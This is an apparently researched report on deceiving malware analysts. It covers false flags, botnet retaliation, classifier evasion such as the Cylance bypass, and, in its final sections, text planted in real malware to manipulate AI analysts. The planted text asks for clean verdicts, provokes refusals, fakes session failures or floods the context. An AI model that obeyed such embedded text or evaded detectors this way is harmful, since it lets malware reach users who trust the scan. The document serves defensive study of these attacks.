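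A second copy of the wiping component supported this conclusion. The attackers seem to have changed it in a hurry on the day of the attack, removing a 60-minute delay before it shut computers down. This copy's header appeared genuine, probably because they forgot to add the fake one. The file's recorded build time, less than two hours after the attack on the hotels began, could be false. However, someone in France uploaded the file to VirusTotal that same day, so it can't have been made later.

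Dark Reading's *Olympic Destroyer's 'False Flag' Changes the Game* quotes Igor Soumenkov of Kaspersky as saying that the company had "100% confidence this is not Lazarus Group". The forgery alone couldn't justify complete confidence, because Lazarus could in principle have planted a fake clue against itself, expecting analysts to expose it. Kaspersky considered this possibility and found it unlikely, partly because the attackers couldn't know whether anyone would notice the header, let alone discover that it was fake.

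The forgery also didn't reveal the real attacker, and in March 2018 Kaspersky's *The Olympic False Flag* still called the attacker's identity an open question. In October 2020, the US Department of Justice charged six officers of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency, over Olympic Destroyer and other attacks. Prosecutors called the attempt to blame North Korea a failed "false flag", an operation disguised as someone else's work, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Russian intelligence officers charged by US for cyberattacks*. An indictment is only an accusation, but governments can draw on intercepted messages and informants that are usually unavailable to companies studying the malware.

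### Storm's counterattacks

In 2007 the operators of Storm, a large network of infected computers used mainly to send spam, began launching denial-of-service attacks on people who probed it. These attacks send a target so much traffic that its internet connection fails. That August a security group for American universities told about 200 member institutions that scanning their own networks for infected computers could provoke an attack. InformationWeek's *Storm Botnet Puts Up Defenses And Starts Attacking Back* reported that the attacks could last more than a day.

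Joe Stewart, a researcher at the security company SecureWorks, thought the Storm Worm attacks were automatic because they began almost immediately after a scan. In *Universities warned of Storm Worm attacks* (The Register, 2007), he suggested that the operators wanted to stop people from monitoring the infected computers and downloading the malware. SecureWorks later reported a direct test, quoted in *Storm Worm's DDoS Attitude* (Danchev, 2007). With help from their internet providers, investigators provoked attacks on themselves by probing several of Storm's relay computers in quick succession. Storm responded regularly, and in one case the flood lasted about two hours.

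This is good evidence that some of the attacks were automatic, but not that all of them were. A month later, Stewart again said, in Dark Reading's *Massive botnet can launch denial-of-service attacks on those who threaten it*, that a person might be reading the logs and choosing targets. An automatic response also couldn't tell a malware researcher from a university technician doing a routine check.

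Josh Corman of IBM told a conference that the attacks had made researchers afraid to publish what they had learned about Storm and had cut some of them off from the internet for days (Greene, 2007, *Storm worm strikes back at security pros*). Each attack also revealed the addresses of infected computers, but Danchev thought the operators could accept this because they had more infected computers than they needed.

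The attacks didn't stop research on Storm for long. Holz, Steiner and colleagues (2008) warned in *Measurements and Mitigation of Peer-to-Peer-based Botnets* that the attacker might notice an infiltrator and strike back, but they joined Storm's network anyway and published a detailed study. By that summer, so many researchers were measuring Storm that they interfered with each other's work, and Enright, Voelker and colleagues repeat a conference joke in *Storm* that the network would eventually shrink to a handful of real infected computers surrounded by an army of researchers.

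In late 2007, a measuring program run by Enright and colleagues at the University of California, San Diego, suddenly slowed down. They found no mistake in their own code, then discovered that computers with Chinese addresses were flooding the program with traffic. When they blocked those addresses, the flood resumed from others. They too never established who was responsible, whether rival criminals, other researchers or someone else.

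Researchers eventually found a way to tell computers infected with Storm from impostors. Because of a flaw in how the malware chose random identification numbers, the infected computers' numbers followed a pattern. Most impostors didn't know about the pattern, but anyone who did could imitate it, so it was useful evidence only while few people knew about it.

At least one attack that looked like retaliation was aimed at someone else. A SecureWorks analysis on the website of Sophos, another security company, describes how Storm's operators hit the anti-spam organisation Spamhaus in January 2007 while attacking a rival spam gang. The gang had apparently redirected some of its web addresses to Spamhaus's server to get rid of the flood of traffic, and Storm's operators then updated their target list with the server's address. The analysis also reports real retaliation in the same period, including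 an attack on its author's personal website.

### Rombertik's trap

Eight years later, analysts found malware that seemed to punish them on their own machines. In May 2015, Baker and Chiu of Cisco Talos described Rombertik as a program that stole what people typed into their web browsers. Its packer added 75 images and more than 8,000 functions that never ran. This filler made up over 97% of the file, so an analyst who tried to read every function would have spent most of the time on unused code. The program also stalled by writing to memory 960 million times, and a tool that recorded each write would have produced a log of more than 100 gigabytes.

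Rombertik's destructive part drew much more attention. Before stealing data, Rombertik made a final check. If the check failed, it tried to overwrite the part of the disk that a computer needs to start up. If it couldn't do that, it encrypted the user's files. Baker and Chiu concluded that Rombertik destroyed the computer's data when it detected analysis, and called it unique for doing so.

Symantec concluded instead that the check was aimed at criminals who tried to use the malware without paying for it. Rombertik was a new version of Carbon Grabber, a kit that its makers sold to less skilled criminals, and each copy sent stolen data to one customer's server. Someone who obtained a copy without paying might try to redirect the data to a different server, and the check detected one way of doing that. Symantec found no other way to trigger the destruction. Naked Security, a news site run by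 Sophos, likewise suggested that another criminal trying to reuse the malware might trigger it.

Symantec's explanation is more convincing. After the damage, the screen showed the message "Carbon crack attempt, failed", which fits an anti-piracy measure, though a message is easy to fake. The check also protected the data that tied the copy to its customer's server, which is better evidence. Neither company reported that a debugger or sandbox alone would trigger the damage, and when Rombertik's separate sandbox checks found signs of analysis, the program simply quit.

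Baker and Chiu probably mistook a dispute between criminals for an attack on analysts. Paganini (2015), in *Rombertik destroys the MBR to prevent unauthorized use of the malware*, reported Symantec's explanation within weeks of the first account. Baker and Chiu were still right about the danger, because an analyst who altered the protected data while studying the program could have lost the contents of a machine.

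### Hostile files and the tools that open them

Static analysis is usually the safer way to study malware because the program never runs, but the analyst's tools still have to interpret data that the attacker wrote. A file may contain a false length or point to a place that doesn't exist. A tool that doesn't allow for this may crash or, in the worst case, run instructions hidden in the file. Researchers have found such flaws in antivirus products and reverse-engineering tools, and the makers have fixed them once discovered. The risk remains because these tools handle many complicated formats, and attackers can send them files that no ordinary program would produce.

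Data can crash an analyst's tools even when it contains no malicious program. When Enright and colleagues first connected their measuring program to Storm's network, it kept crashing on invalid addresses. Some came from faulty software, and others from people who had made them invalid on purpose. The program couldn't run for more than a few minutes until the researchers stopped assuming that incoming messages were valid.

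According to Corman, Storm could stop an antivirus program from scanning anything while the program still appeared to be running. The infected computer's owner would see no alarm and might conclude that the machine was clean, so this kind of silent failure can be worse than a crash.

Attackers have also offered analysts harmful tools. In September 2022 someone published a free program for reverse engineers that downloaded symbols, which are the names and other details that make a compiled program easier to follow. It looked useful, and its makers updated it several times. Google's *Active North Korean campaign targeting security researchers* (2023) revealed that it could also download and run any code its makers chose. Google advised users to make sure their systems were clean, probably by reinstalling the operating system.

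### A friendly message from another researcher

The makers of the symbol tool belonged to a North Korean group that had spent years befriending security researchers. Google first exposed the group's methods in January 2021. *New campaign targeting security researchers* (Weidemann, 2021) describes how the attackers started a research blog and promoted it through several Twitter accounts. The blog analysed publicly known software flaws and included guest posts by real researchers who didn't know who ran it.

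The attackers then asked particular researchers to work with them on a software flaw. Those who agreed received a project folder of the kind programmers routinely exchange. It contained working material and malware that ran when the researcher built the project. Other researchers only followed a link to the blog, and soon afterwards their computers had a backdoor. Those computers were running up-to-date versions of Windows and Chrome, and Google couldn't yet explain how the attackers had got in.

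The targets specialised in finding flaws in software, so they weren't necessarily malware analysts. Weidemann doesn't give a motive, but such researchers often know about unfixed flaws, and this knowledge would be valuable to an attacker. The attackers also posted a video that supposedly showed them exploiting a recently fixed flaw in Microsoft's Windows Defender. Viewers noticed that it was fake, and the attackers used a second account to insist that it was real.

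Later in 2021, after it had been exposed, the group created a website for an invented security company, as The Record's *Google* reported. In 2023 it talked with one researcher for months before moving the conversation to an encrypted messaging app. Once it had gained a target's trust, it sent a file that exploited a flaw unknown to the software's maker.

Software updates couldn't fully protect against these attacks. Weidemann advised researchers to use separate physical or virtual machines for web browsing, contact with other researchers, files from outside and their own work. An attacker who compromises one machine then doesn't automatically get access to the others. Separation doesn't prevent the deception, however, and a researcher who moves a trusted colleague's file to the wrong machine loses much of the protection.

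### Cheap clues and costly ones

Analysts who suspect deception can ask how much effort an attacker would have needed to create each clue. The table lists the main clues from these cases, roughly from least to most effort.

| Clue | What it would take to fake | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Names and messages | Typing different text | The bank-theft file name in Olympic Destroyer |
| Build time | Changing one field | Rombertik used this field to store unrelated data |
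| Similar code | Copying a public tool or a published routine | Olympic Destroyer's use of Mimikatz |
| Rich header | Copying it is easy, but making the program match takes more work | The mismatch that Kaspersky found |
| Working habits | Imitating another group throughout an operation | Lazarus's long passwords |
| Records kept by others | Deceiving or breaking into several organisations | Hotel network logs and VirusTotal's upload time |

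The string naming Mustang Panda in the LOTUSLITE file belongs in the first row, whether a person or an AI analyst reads it.

A clue that is easy to forge can't be very strong evidence, however distinctive it looks. The Rich header seemed almost conclusive because no unrelated file shared it, but that made only an accidental match unlikely, not a forged one. Suppose one rival attacker in twenty would copy the header to frame Lazarus. A match would then multiply the odds that Lazarus was responsible by at most twenty, even if the chance of an accidental match were one in a billion.

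Clues that are harder to fake aren't always decisive. A more careful forger might have built the wiping component with the 1998 tools, leaving Kaspersky no mismatch to find. Outside records also have limits. Kaspersky obtained access to a hotel server, the hotel's network logs and details from the company that had sold the attackers a server in Argentina. From these, Kaspersky learned what the attackers did and when, but not who they were, because the buyer had used an email address and a VPN that concealed their identity. A known Russian-speaking group had used the same services, but anyone could pay for them with bitcoin.

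Investigators can also contaminate the evidence themselves. Olympic Destroyer added the passwords it stole to a list inside each new copy, which let Kaspersky trace the worm back to at least three starting points. But some researchers had run the worm in sandboxes and uploaded the resulting copies to VirusTotal, so some lists included passwords from the researchers' machines. Kaspersky had to recognise and exclude these.

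Corroboration is therefore most useful when the clues come from sources that one attacker couldn't easily have manipulated together. One forger may have planted all five suspicious strings in a file. A hotel's network log and a hosting company's sales record are more independent, which is one reason analysts track provenance. Talos concluded from the Olympic case that analysts should question any attribution that relies on software alone.

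Analysts also have to consider that a strange detail may mean nothing. Olympic Destroyer loaded data structures that also appear in a public attack tool associated with NotPetya, but never used them. Talos thought they were probably a trap for analysts but acknowledged that they might be left over from an unfinished feature. Microsoft announced that the malware contained a related attack, then withdrew the claim a few days later.

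Many analysts state how confident they are in each conclusion. Talos had only moderate confidence that Olympic Destroyer was the malware used at the Games, and it declined to name a culprit. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre later blamed the GRU with "high confidence", as Silicon UK's *US DoJ Charges Six Russian GRU Officers For Cyberattacks* reported. Confidence levels may also differ within a single investigation. By March 2018 Kaspersky had very strong evidence that the header was fake and good reasons to doubt that Lazarus was responsible, but only weak evidence about who was.

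## What happened when detectors became machine-learning models?

A machine-learning classifier is a program that learns from labelled examples to sort things into categories, in this case malicious and harmless files. It gives each clue whatever weight best separated the examples, even if an attacker could easily change that clue. Human analysts can discount a clue that would be easy to fake, but a classifier can't unless its makers design it to.

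In the years before language models, antivirus companies added classifiers to their signatures and hand-written rules, and a few built products around the classifiers. Unlike a signature, a classifier can flag a new file because it resembles known malware in many small ways.

### From a file to a score

Most companies keep their classifiers secret. In *EMBER*, Anderson and Roth (2018) released measurements from 1.1 million Windows programs and a simple classifier they had trained on 600,000 of them. They traced the general approach back to at least 2001.

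The classifier converts a program's file into a list of 2,351 numbers without running the program. The numbers describe features such as the file's size, the Windows functions it imports, the layout of its sections, how often each byte value occurs and how many pieces of text look like web addresses. Because a program can use any number of names, a formula assigns each name to one of a fixed set of slots.

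The numbers then go through 100 small decision trees. Each tree asks a series of yes-or-no questions about them and ends with a value, v, which is positive if the answers are more typical of malware and negative if they are more typical of harmless files. The classifier adds up the values and converts the sum to a score between 0 and 1:

score = 1 / (1 + e^−(v₁ + v₂ + … + v₁₀₀))

Someone still has to choose the score at which the classifier raises an alarm. With a threshold of 0.871, it caught about 93% of the malware in a separate test and wrongly flagged fewer than one harmless file in 1,000. When Anderson and Roth allowed one false alarm per 100 harmless files, it caught more than 98%. They called the collection relatively easy, because they had labelled a file malicious only if more than 40 antivirus products flagged it, and harmless only if none did.

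A classifier can also learn the wrong distinction. Anderson and Roth tested an older Adobe classifier that used only seven features, and it flagged 53% of the harmless files. Most of its harmless training examples had come from Windows, so it may have learned to tell Microsoft's files from everyone else's. The age of its training data could also explain the errors, and the test couldn't separate the two explanations.

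Researchers still use and extend this kind of classifier. *EMBER2024* (2025) adds measurements of the Rich header, the block of data that Olympic Destroyer's makers copied from Lazarus malware. A classifier can therefore use data from a forged header to compute its score.

Irrelevant content can change the score because the classifier measures all the data in a file, including data the program never uses. Quiring, Pirch and colleagues call this mismatch a semantic gap in *Against All Odds* (2020). Suppose 20% of a malicious file consists of byte values that the classifier associates with malware. If an attacker doubles the file's length by adding data that contains none of those values, their share falls to 10%. Some of the trees may then give lower values and bring the total below the threshold, even though the program behaves exactly as before. Adding unused data is also less likely to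 break the malware than changing working code.

Defenders can get partial protection from a monotonic classifier, whose malware score never falls when a feature increases. If the features are counts rather than proportions, adding data to a file can't lower any of them, so the added data can't make the file look safer. But such a classifier can't use the presence of any feature as evidence that a file is benign, and it generally detects malware less well. Quiring and colleagues therefore used one only alongside other models.

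### The Cylance case

Cylance, which belonged to BlackBerry, sold an antivirus product that used a neural network to judge programs. In July 2019 the Australian security company Skylight Cyber reported that it could get nearly 90% of 384 malicious files past the model by exploiting a bias in it, according to a summary in the AI Incident Database. Loeb (2019) pointed out in *Skylight Says Cylance Can Be Bypassed; Cylance Says, 'Not So Fast, There!'* that Skylight had not warned Cylance before publishing.

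Three days later BlackBerry Cylance (2019) confirmed the problem but denied that the bypass was universal. It said the technique defeated one of the product's anti-malware components in certain circumstances. The company had already corrected the scoring that ran on its own servers, and it promised to update customers' computers within days.

CERT/CC, an American centre that coordinates reports of software flaws, published *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* in 2019. The note gives a reported success rate of about 85% for the bypass, and a rate of 50% from Cylance's internal tests. CERT/CC judged that even at 50%, finding a version that worked would take little effort, and that unskilled attackers could do it without rewriting their malware.

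Cylance added checks for tampering, changed the model to detect when some features carried too much weight, and removed the features that were easiest to manipulate. It said the flaw was fully fixed. CERT/CC expected that attackers could still evade the model by manipulating the remaining features, so it advised customers to keep other layers of protection and developers to keep using signatures and rules. CERT/CC based its doubts mainly on experience with image recognition, and it knew of no public evidence on whether the structure of program files would limit attackers more than images do.

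*Cylance Antivirus Vulnerability* (2019), an alert from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, directed users to the patch, as CISA would for any other software flaw. A missing signature usually exposes a scanner's customers to one piece of malware or one family, but the bias in Cylance's model helped several unrelated families evade detection, including the banking malware Zeus and Dridex. Every customer with the same model had the same weakness, so an attacker could experiment on one copy and expect the result to work elsewhere.

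Sharing a model also made the repair faster, because Cylance could correct its central scoring once for everyone and send the rest of the fix automatically. A company's own private classifier would have been harder to study, but the company would have had to find and fix the classifier's mistakes itself.

### Three years of public contests

Some evidence on CERT/CC's open question came within weeks. In August 2019, Endgame and the testing company MRG Effitas opened a contest in which people altered malware to get it past classifiers while keeping the malware working. Similar contests followed in 2020 and 2021, and the 2021 contest included a challenge with phishing pages, which are fake websites that steal passwords.

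| Contest | Detectors | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Malware, 2019 | Three public models | 11 of about 70 registered people got past at least one model, and at least two got all 50 files past all three |
| Malware, 2020 | One public model and two submitted defences | Five of about 60 got past at least one, and one team got all 50 files past all three |
| Phishing, 2021 | Seven models | Four teams got all ten pages past all seven |

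The contests gave attackers advantages that criminals often lack. According to Elastic's *Machine Learning Static Evasion Competition*, the 2019 contestants had the models' code and internal settings. In all three years, contestants could try repeatedly without being blocked or arrested, and the classifiers judged a file or page without the other defenses in a commercial product.

MRG Effitas' *Machine learning evasion contest* reports that ordinary antivirus signatures still caught many of the files that had fooled the models in 2019. The company recommended combining signatures, machine learning and behaviour monitoring, though it expected the combination to produce more false alarms. Classifiers already had trouble with legitimate packed programs. When MRG Effitas packed the Windows calculator, some machine-learning products flagged it. Most of these products couldn't unpack a file, so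 they judged the packer instead.

The 2020 contest tested defences as well. Each had to catch at least 90% of ordinary malware, wrongly flag at most 1% of harmless files and return a result within five seconds. Quiring and colleagues won with a system that flagged a file if any of its components did. It combined several classifiers with signatures, checks for suspicious unused space and a record of earlier files, used to recognise an attacker who kept submitting slightly different versions of the same file.

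Altered files got past this system 23% of the time, compared with 58% for the other submitted defence and 94% for the public model. These rates are useful for comparing the defences, but they probably overstate how often an attack would succeed, because the organisers seem to have counted only working files that had already beaten at least one detector. The team that got every file past the winning defence used obfuscation, which a system limited to static analysis could not undo, while an entry that relied on an automated search got none past it.

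CUJO AI's *Machine Learning Security Evasion Competition 2020 Results and Behind the Scenes* reports how commercial scanners handled files from the contest. An organiser uploaded ten of the original files to VirusTotal, where on average 79% of the products detected them. For the attack winners' versions, which evaded every model in the contest, the average fell only to 62%. A simple repackaging that had nothing to do with machine learning lowered it more, to 53%. Ten files are a small sample, and products on VirusTotal may behave differently from those that customers run.

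For the last five days of the 2020 contest, a bug caused the checking system to accept altered malware that no longer worked, and the organisers had to change the winner afterwards. Researchers who count evasions without confirming that the malware still runs can also count broken files as successes.

### Did real attackers need the mathematics?

By then academics had published thousands of papers on fooling machine-learning models. Many of the attacks used gradients. A gradient shows how much a model's score would change if each input number changed slightly, so an attacker who can calculate it knows which changes will help most. If x is the original input and M(x) the model's correct answer, the attacker looks for a change ε such that

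M(x + ε) ≠ M(x)

although the true answer is still the same. For malware, the altered file must also still run.

*Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) argued that such papers assumed knowledge and effort that real attackers seldom needed. Anderson had also co-written *EMBER* and helped organise the contests. The group reviewed 88 papers published at four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021. They found that 89% considered only neural networks and 63% tested attacks on images, while just 5% dealt with malware, phishing or network intrusions. Only a fifth experimented on systems in real use. EMBER's classifier consists of decision trees, whose scores change in jumps, so it has no useful gradient to calculate.

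Real systems also contain much more than one model. Facebook's spam defences first look for automated activity, then for fake or stolen accounts, then for unusual behaviour, and only then examine the content. Spammers usually can't tell which layer blocked them. An attack that needs thousands of trial posts may therefore fail before it reaches the model that most papers study.

Apruzzese and colleagues studied what attackers do in practice by examining pages that a commercial phishing detector had marked as uncertain. There were 9,174 such pages in July 2022, and they went through about 4,600 until they had found 100 that might have been deliberate attempts to fool the detector. These pages used simple methods that didn't require computing gradients, such as blurring logos and altering company names. Phishers had used some of these methods for decades.

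The contests provide similar evidence. Contestants in 2019 could have calculated gradients for any model that had them, but the successful approaches that MRG Effitas described used simple changes to files. Quiring and colleagues found that most attackers in 2020 relied on their knowledge of Windows programs and seemed to pay little attention to how the models learned.

The number of queries was also a poor measure of effort. In the 2021 phishing challenge, the winning team of two made 320 queries to the detectors and finished on day 42, while one person working alone made 608 and finished on day 12. The dates exaggerate the difference in working time because the winners had waited to see how others did, but papers that count only queries leave out people's time.

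Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at Sophos, made the economic argument in a public discussion that Apruzzese and colleagues reproduce. Berlin thought that calculating the right change took little effort compared with building a tool that could produce many varied attacks with no obvious common feature. Berlin bet that if criminals used most of the published attacks on a large scale, Sophos would block them within hours. This is an informed opinion from someone whose company sells the defence, and nobody tested the prediction.

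The phishing evidence has a gap that favours the argument, because the researchers examined only pages about which the detector was uncertain. A very successful attack would have made the detector confident that the page was harmless, which would have kept the page out of the sample. Investigators also can't reliably tell from a finished page whether its maker used a gradient or guessed. In a talk in February 2023, Apruzzese and colleagues conceded that they could not yet prove the claim in their paper's title. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) still cites the lack of evidence that any real intruder has used gradients, but that lack is weaker support if investigators couldn't recognise gradient use.

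Skylight had to study Cylance's model closely, but CERT/CC concluded that unskilled attackers could then use the result. Malware authors had long copied other people's sandbox checks and bought their packers, and they could reuse attacks on classifiers in the same way. Attackers can also use trial and error instead of calculation, which *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) treats as a real possibility. Criminals already had private scanning services for testing files before release.

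Battista Biggio, an academic who studies these attacks, said in the exchange with Berlin that the research is also useful because even an attack no criminal would bother with can reveal that a model hasn't learned what its makers think it has. Cylance's bias was that kind of mistake, and customers were better off once the company knew about it.

Apruzzese and colleagues are probably right about most attackers up to 2022, but attackers may have kept to low-effort methods only because those still worked, as many seem to have done with packers. Quiring and colleagues expected attackers to probe more systematically as classifiers became harder to fool.

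Classifiers gave attackers one new opportunity, to change a file's score by adding data that never has to run. Text in a file that misleads a language model doesn't have to run either. Unpacking routines and sandbox checks do, so analysts can observe them. Running the program won't expose the added data or text, but it can expose the malware's behaviour, which the additions don't hide.

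## What have attackers tried against AI analysts so far?

Malware authors have aimed text at AI analysts since at least January 2025. Much of it sits in comments, which are notes in the code that don't affect how the malware runs. The text tries to get the AI to declare the malware clean, refuse to analyze it, believe that its working session has failed, or use up its capacity before it reaches the harmful code. Public reports give good evidence of these aims but much less evidence that anyone achieved them.

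### Asking for a clean verdict

The oldest example with a firm date is FRUITSHELL, a short PowerShell script from January 2025 that gives an attacker remote control of a computer. *Ignore all instructions and read this blog*, a study for Cisco Talos (Fetterman, 2026), describes a two-line comment addressed to AI models at the top of the script. In the comment, the malware's developer claims that the script needs no analysis because it only does some harmless arithmetic, but the script contains no such arithmetic.

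Nobody seems to have named FRUITSHELL's author, who may not have been a criminal. Expert Insights' *New AI-Enabled Malware Adapts Its Behavior Mid-Attack*, which summarises Google's November 2025 findings, calls the script publicly available, and Fetterman links to a copy on GitHub. Security testers often share scripts like this. But Google had seen it in active use, so somebody was attacking real computers with it.

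In early June 2025, a user in the Netherlands anonymously uploaded another example to VirusTotal. Its author had named it Skynet and included text meant to replace an AI model's instructions and make it report the file as clean. Check Point Research's *In the Wild* (2025) describes the program as half finished. The program collected sensitive files but only printed them on the screen, and it prepared resources it never used. Hendrik de Bruin, a consultant at the security company Check Point, told The Stack that it was "definitely not at a nation-state level of sophistication".

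Skynet also used older tricks. It looked for signs of a virtual machine, including the type of network card, a kind of check that Maffia and colleagues found had become less common by 2020. Check Point didn't know why Skynet's author added the text for AI models, but suggested practical interest, curiosity or a personal statement. Neither of the two OpenAI models that Check Point tested followed the text's instructions.

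The third case involves npm, a public library from which JavaScript programmers download packages of ready-made code. The Hacker News (2025) reported in December that the security company Koi had found a package posing as an add-on for a popular code-checking tool. The package stole passwords and access keys from programmers' computers. Its author had also included a sentence assuring the reader that the code was legitimate, though no part of the program used that sentence.

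Programmers had downloaded the package 18,988 times, and it was still available when the news came out. Koi found that an automated project for checking open-source packages had identified an earlier version as malicious in February 2024, but npm never removed it. The attacker then published new versions. Public databases of dangerous packages listed only the old version number, so anyone who installed a newer one got no warning. These failures explain the package's survival without assuming that an AI made a mistake.

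Koi did not know whether the sentence had fooled any security tool. Koi's own scanner, which looks for attempts to manipulate AI, flagged the package because of the sentence.

### Provoking a refusal

By 2026 some attackers had stopped asking AI analysts for a favourable verdict and were trying to trigger a refusal instead. Companies that build language models train them to decline certain requests, such as those for help with weapons. Many also add a guardrail, a separate filter that checks the model's inputs and outputs and can replace an answer with a refusal. An attacker who triggers the guardrail can block the model's answer without having to persuade the model of anything.

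One such attempt used Shai-Hulud, a worm that spreads through software packages. David Cohen's *The malware that wants your AI scanner to look away* (2026), written for the software company JFrog, describes a sample from a wave of attacks that June. As usual for this worm, the malicious code was heavily obfuscated and ran as soon as someone installed the package. The attackers had placed text resembling classified documents about weapons before the code. They didn't claim that the file was safe, and Cohen concluded that they wanted the AI scanner to give no verdict.

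JFrog gave the file to several AI products in the ways people normally use them. Anthropic's Claude refused in every setting, including its chatbot and its coding agent. Google's Gemini identified the malware in its chatbot, but a guardrail blocked the answer when JFrog used the API. ChatGPT, DeepSeek and a locally run copy of Qwen all read the file to the end and pointed out the planted text and the hidden code.

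In some blocked cases, Cohen could watch the model begin to flag the suspicious code, and even the planted text, before the guardrail deleted its answer and substituted a refusal. Cohen therefore thought the difference between products came from their guardrails rather than from how well the models understood malware.

This is the clearest public evidence that text in real malware has worked against real AI products. It comes from one file, though, and companies adjust their guardrails often, so the results from June may no longer hold. JFrog also tested general assistants, where a person who gets a refusal can see that something went wrong and open the file in another tool. An automated scanner might record a refusal as "nothing found" and let the package through, which is what the attackers needed, but JFrog didn't identify a scanner that had done this.

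Hades, a related campaign, attacked Python programmers in the same month. According to SC Media, the security company Socket found 37 malicious files across 19 packages in PyPI, Python's equivalent of npm. The attackers chose packages for analyzing biological data and tried to steal access keys and other credentials. The security company Endor Labs found that one of these packages contained a fake classified briefing with requests for help with biological and nuclear weapons. The credential-stealing code came after the briefing.

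The Hades attackers tried to get clean reports from AI analysts as well as trigger refusals. ESET's *GuardBreaker* (2026) cites a StepSecurity finding that text in the same campaign instructed any AI reader to ignore the malicious code and report the package as clean. The two tactics conflict if used on the same model, because a model that refuses won't issue a clean report. The attackers may have been targeting different kinds of scanner, or experimenting.

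It's unclear who was behind Hades. SC Media reports that it follows the same pattern as Mini Shai-Hulud, malware from a group known as TeamPCP. But Dataminr, a company that tracks emerging threats, describes published code for Miasma, another variant of the worm. The sample Dataminr reviewed contained the same kind of text meant to provoke refusals from AI. Resemblance to public code is weak evidence of authorship, as analysts found with the password tool in Olympic Destroyer. Anyone who reuses the worm can also get its text for AI analysts, much as criminals who bought packers got sandbox checks with them.

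Some of the text targets a single product. SentinelLABS's *macOS.Gaslight* (2026) mentions that leaked Shai-Hulud code contained a special string meant to stop Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, from analysing the code. Packer makers had also targeted a single product with their "anti-Anubis" features nearly twenty years earlier.

The case with the clearest target is GuardBreaker, ESET's name for a comment in a script that attackers used in an attack in Ukraine. *Russian hackers plant nuclear weapon prompt in malware* (Markovic, 2026) reported it on 31 August, and ESET published a longer account on 10 September. The comment is a request for help building a nuclear weapon and has nothing to do with the script, which downloaded and installed more malware.

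ESET attributes the script to UAC-0099, a Russia-aligned group. The script installed MATCHBOIL, a loader that only this group is known to use, which is better evidence than a name or message in the file would be. In other recent attacks, the group checked whether well-known analysis tools were running. ESET inferred from the comment that UAC-0099 expected an AI system among the target's defences. That is plausible, but adding a comment takes so little effort that the group could have done it without knowing anything about the target. ESET didn't report any scanner refusing to read the script.

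### False failures and floods of text

SentinelLABS, the research group of the security company SentinelOne, found a more elaborate attempt, macOS.Gaslight, in June 2026. This backdoor for Macs can steal browser data, the history of typed commands and a copy of the file where macOS stores passwords. Someone had uploaded it to VirusTotal on 22 May, and the researchers noticed it after Apple added it to macOS's built-in malware detection.

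The program contains 38 false system messages, about 3.5 kilobytes in total. The software that runs a file-triage agent uses formatting to separate its own messages from the file's contents, and the program's author imitated that formatting. An agent that mistook the false messages for real ones would conclude that its session had expired, that memory or disk space had run out, or that its operations kept failing. SentinelLABS thinks the author wanted the agent to give up, cut its analysis short or refuse to continue.

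Storm's operators could switch off an antivirus program while it still appeared to be running. Gaslight's author tried the opposite, making a working tool look broken. Both methods exploit the analyst's trust in a tool's reported status. The other known attacks on AI analysts in malware consisted of a single block of text or less, so Gaslight's author put more thought than most into how an AI analyst works.

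SentinelLABS has high confidence that Gaslight belongs to a group of Mac malware aligned with North Korea, based partly on Apple's detection rules. Apple assigned the file to a malware family that SentinelLABS associates with North Korean activity, and Apple's rule for a second such family detects a related sample. This evidence depends on Apple having grouped the files correctly, and Apple doesn't usually explain how it groups them.

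When SentinelLABS published its analysis, no static engine on VirusTotal detected Gaslight. This doesn't show that the false messages worked, because conventional engines don't read text as instructions. Other products also had little to copy from the Apple rule, which recognised only this exact file. SentinelLABS studied the program without running it and reported no test of the messages against an AI analyst.

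The fourth aim is to exhaust the model's context window, the limited amount of text it can take in at once. ESET describes an npm package, found by Socket, whose main file contained tens of thousands of repetitions of a short phrase typical of chatbots, followed by the malicious script. The package's author apparently hoped that the model would run out of room, or that the software around it would cut the file short, before the model reached the script. Rombertik's makers had used filler in the same way against human analysts.

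Socket describes the package as a test of AI malware scanners and says it also included prompt injection, comments meant to trigger safety rules, and obfuscated code. The author was therefore pursuing at least two of the four aims at once. The package may well have been a test, since attackers have to try something on a scanner to learn what gets past it. A researcher could have published such a package for the same purpose, and Socket doesn't identify the author in its summary.

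Public reports from October to early December 2026 don't seem to describe a new malware family of this kind, but they do describe a related technique. VirusTotal's *How Some Malicious AI Skills Hide Instructions from Reviewers* (2026) analysed 35,878 skills, which are sets of instructions and code that give an AI agent new abilities, and found that some malicious ones hid instructions from the people or programs that review them. The harmful text in a skill is meant for the agent that will later use it, so the attacker wants to keep it from the reviewer, whereas FRUITSHELL's author wanted the reviewer to read the comment. Hiding instructions in skills is therefore closer to ordinary obfuscation, though the instructions are written in plain language.

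| Case | When it appeared | Who reported it | Suspected actor | Aim of the text | Public evidence that it worked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRUITSHELL | January 2025 | Google, then Fetterman | Unknown | Clean verdict | No known product failure |
| Skynet | June 2025 | Check Point Research | Unknown | Clean verdict | None, and two models ignored it |
| False code-checking add-on | Reported December 2025 | Koi | Unknown npm user | Clean verdict | None known |
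| Shai-Hulud sample | June 2026 | Cohen | Operators of the worm, not named | Refusal | Some AI products refused in a test |
| Hades | June 2026 | Socket, StepSecurity and others | Unclear, resembles TeamPCP's malware | Refusal and clean verdict | No known product failure |
| macOS.Gaslight | May 2026 | SentinelLABS | North Korea-aligned | False session failure | None known |
| Flooded npm package | Reported by September 2026 | Socket | Unknown | Exhausted capacity, also refusal | None known |
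| GuardBreaker | August 2026 | ESET | UAC-0099, Russia-aligned | Refusal | None known |

### How one comment spread

Most of these reports cover one program or one campaign. Fetterman's study, published on 8 October 2026, covers several and gives the best evidence of how the idea spread. It is based on 84 different files collected between January 2025 and July 2026, which Talos sorted into four families called FRUITSHELL, PLOTSAFE, HOLLOWCLAD and MANTLEMAZE.

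In the 15 months after someone first uploaded FRUITSHELL to VirusTotal, Fetterman found its comment, word for word, in nine other scripts. None was a new version of FRUITSHELL, and at least four actors were responsible for them. Some were simple, while others belonged to a more advanced collection that Talos calls ROZESHELL.

The four attackers must have copied the two lines, either from FRUITSHELL or from one another, because they would hardly have written the same words independently. They also kept the original claim about arithmetic instead of writing a description to suit their own scripts, which suggests they gave it little thought. Malware authors had long reused sandbox checks in the same way.

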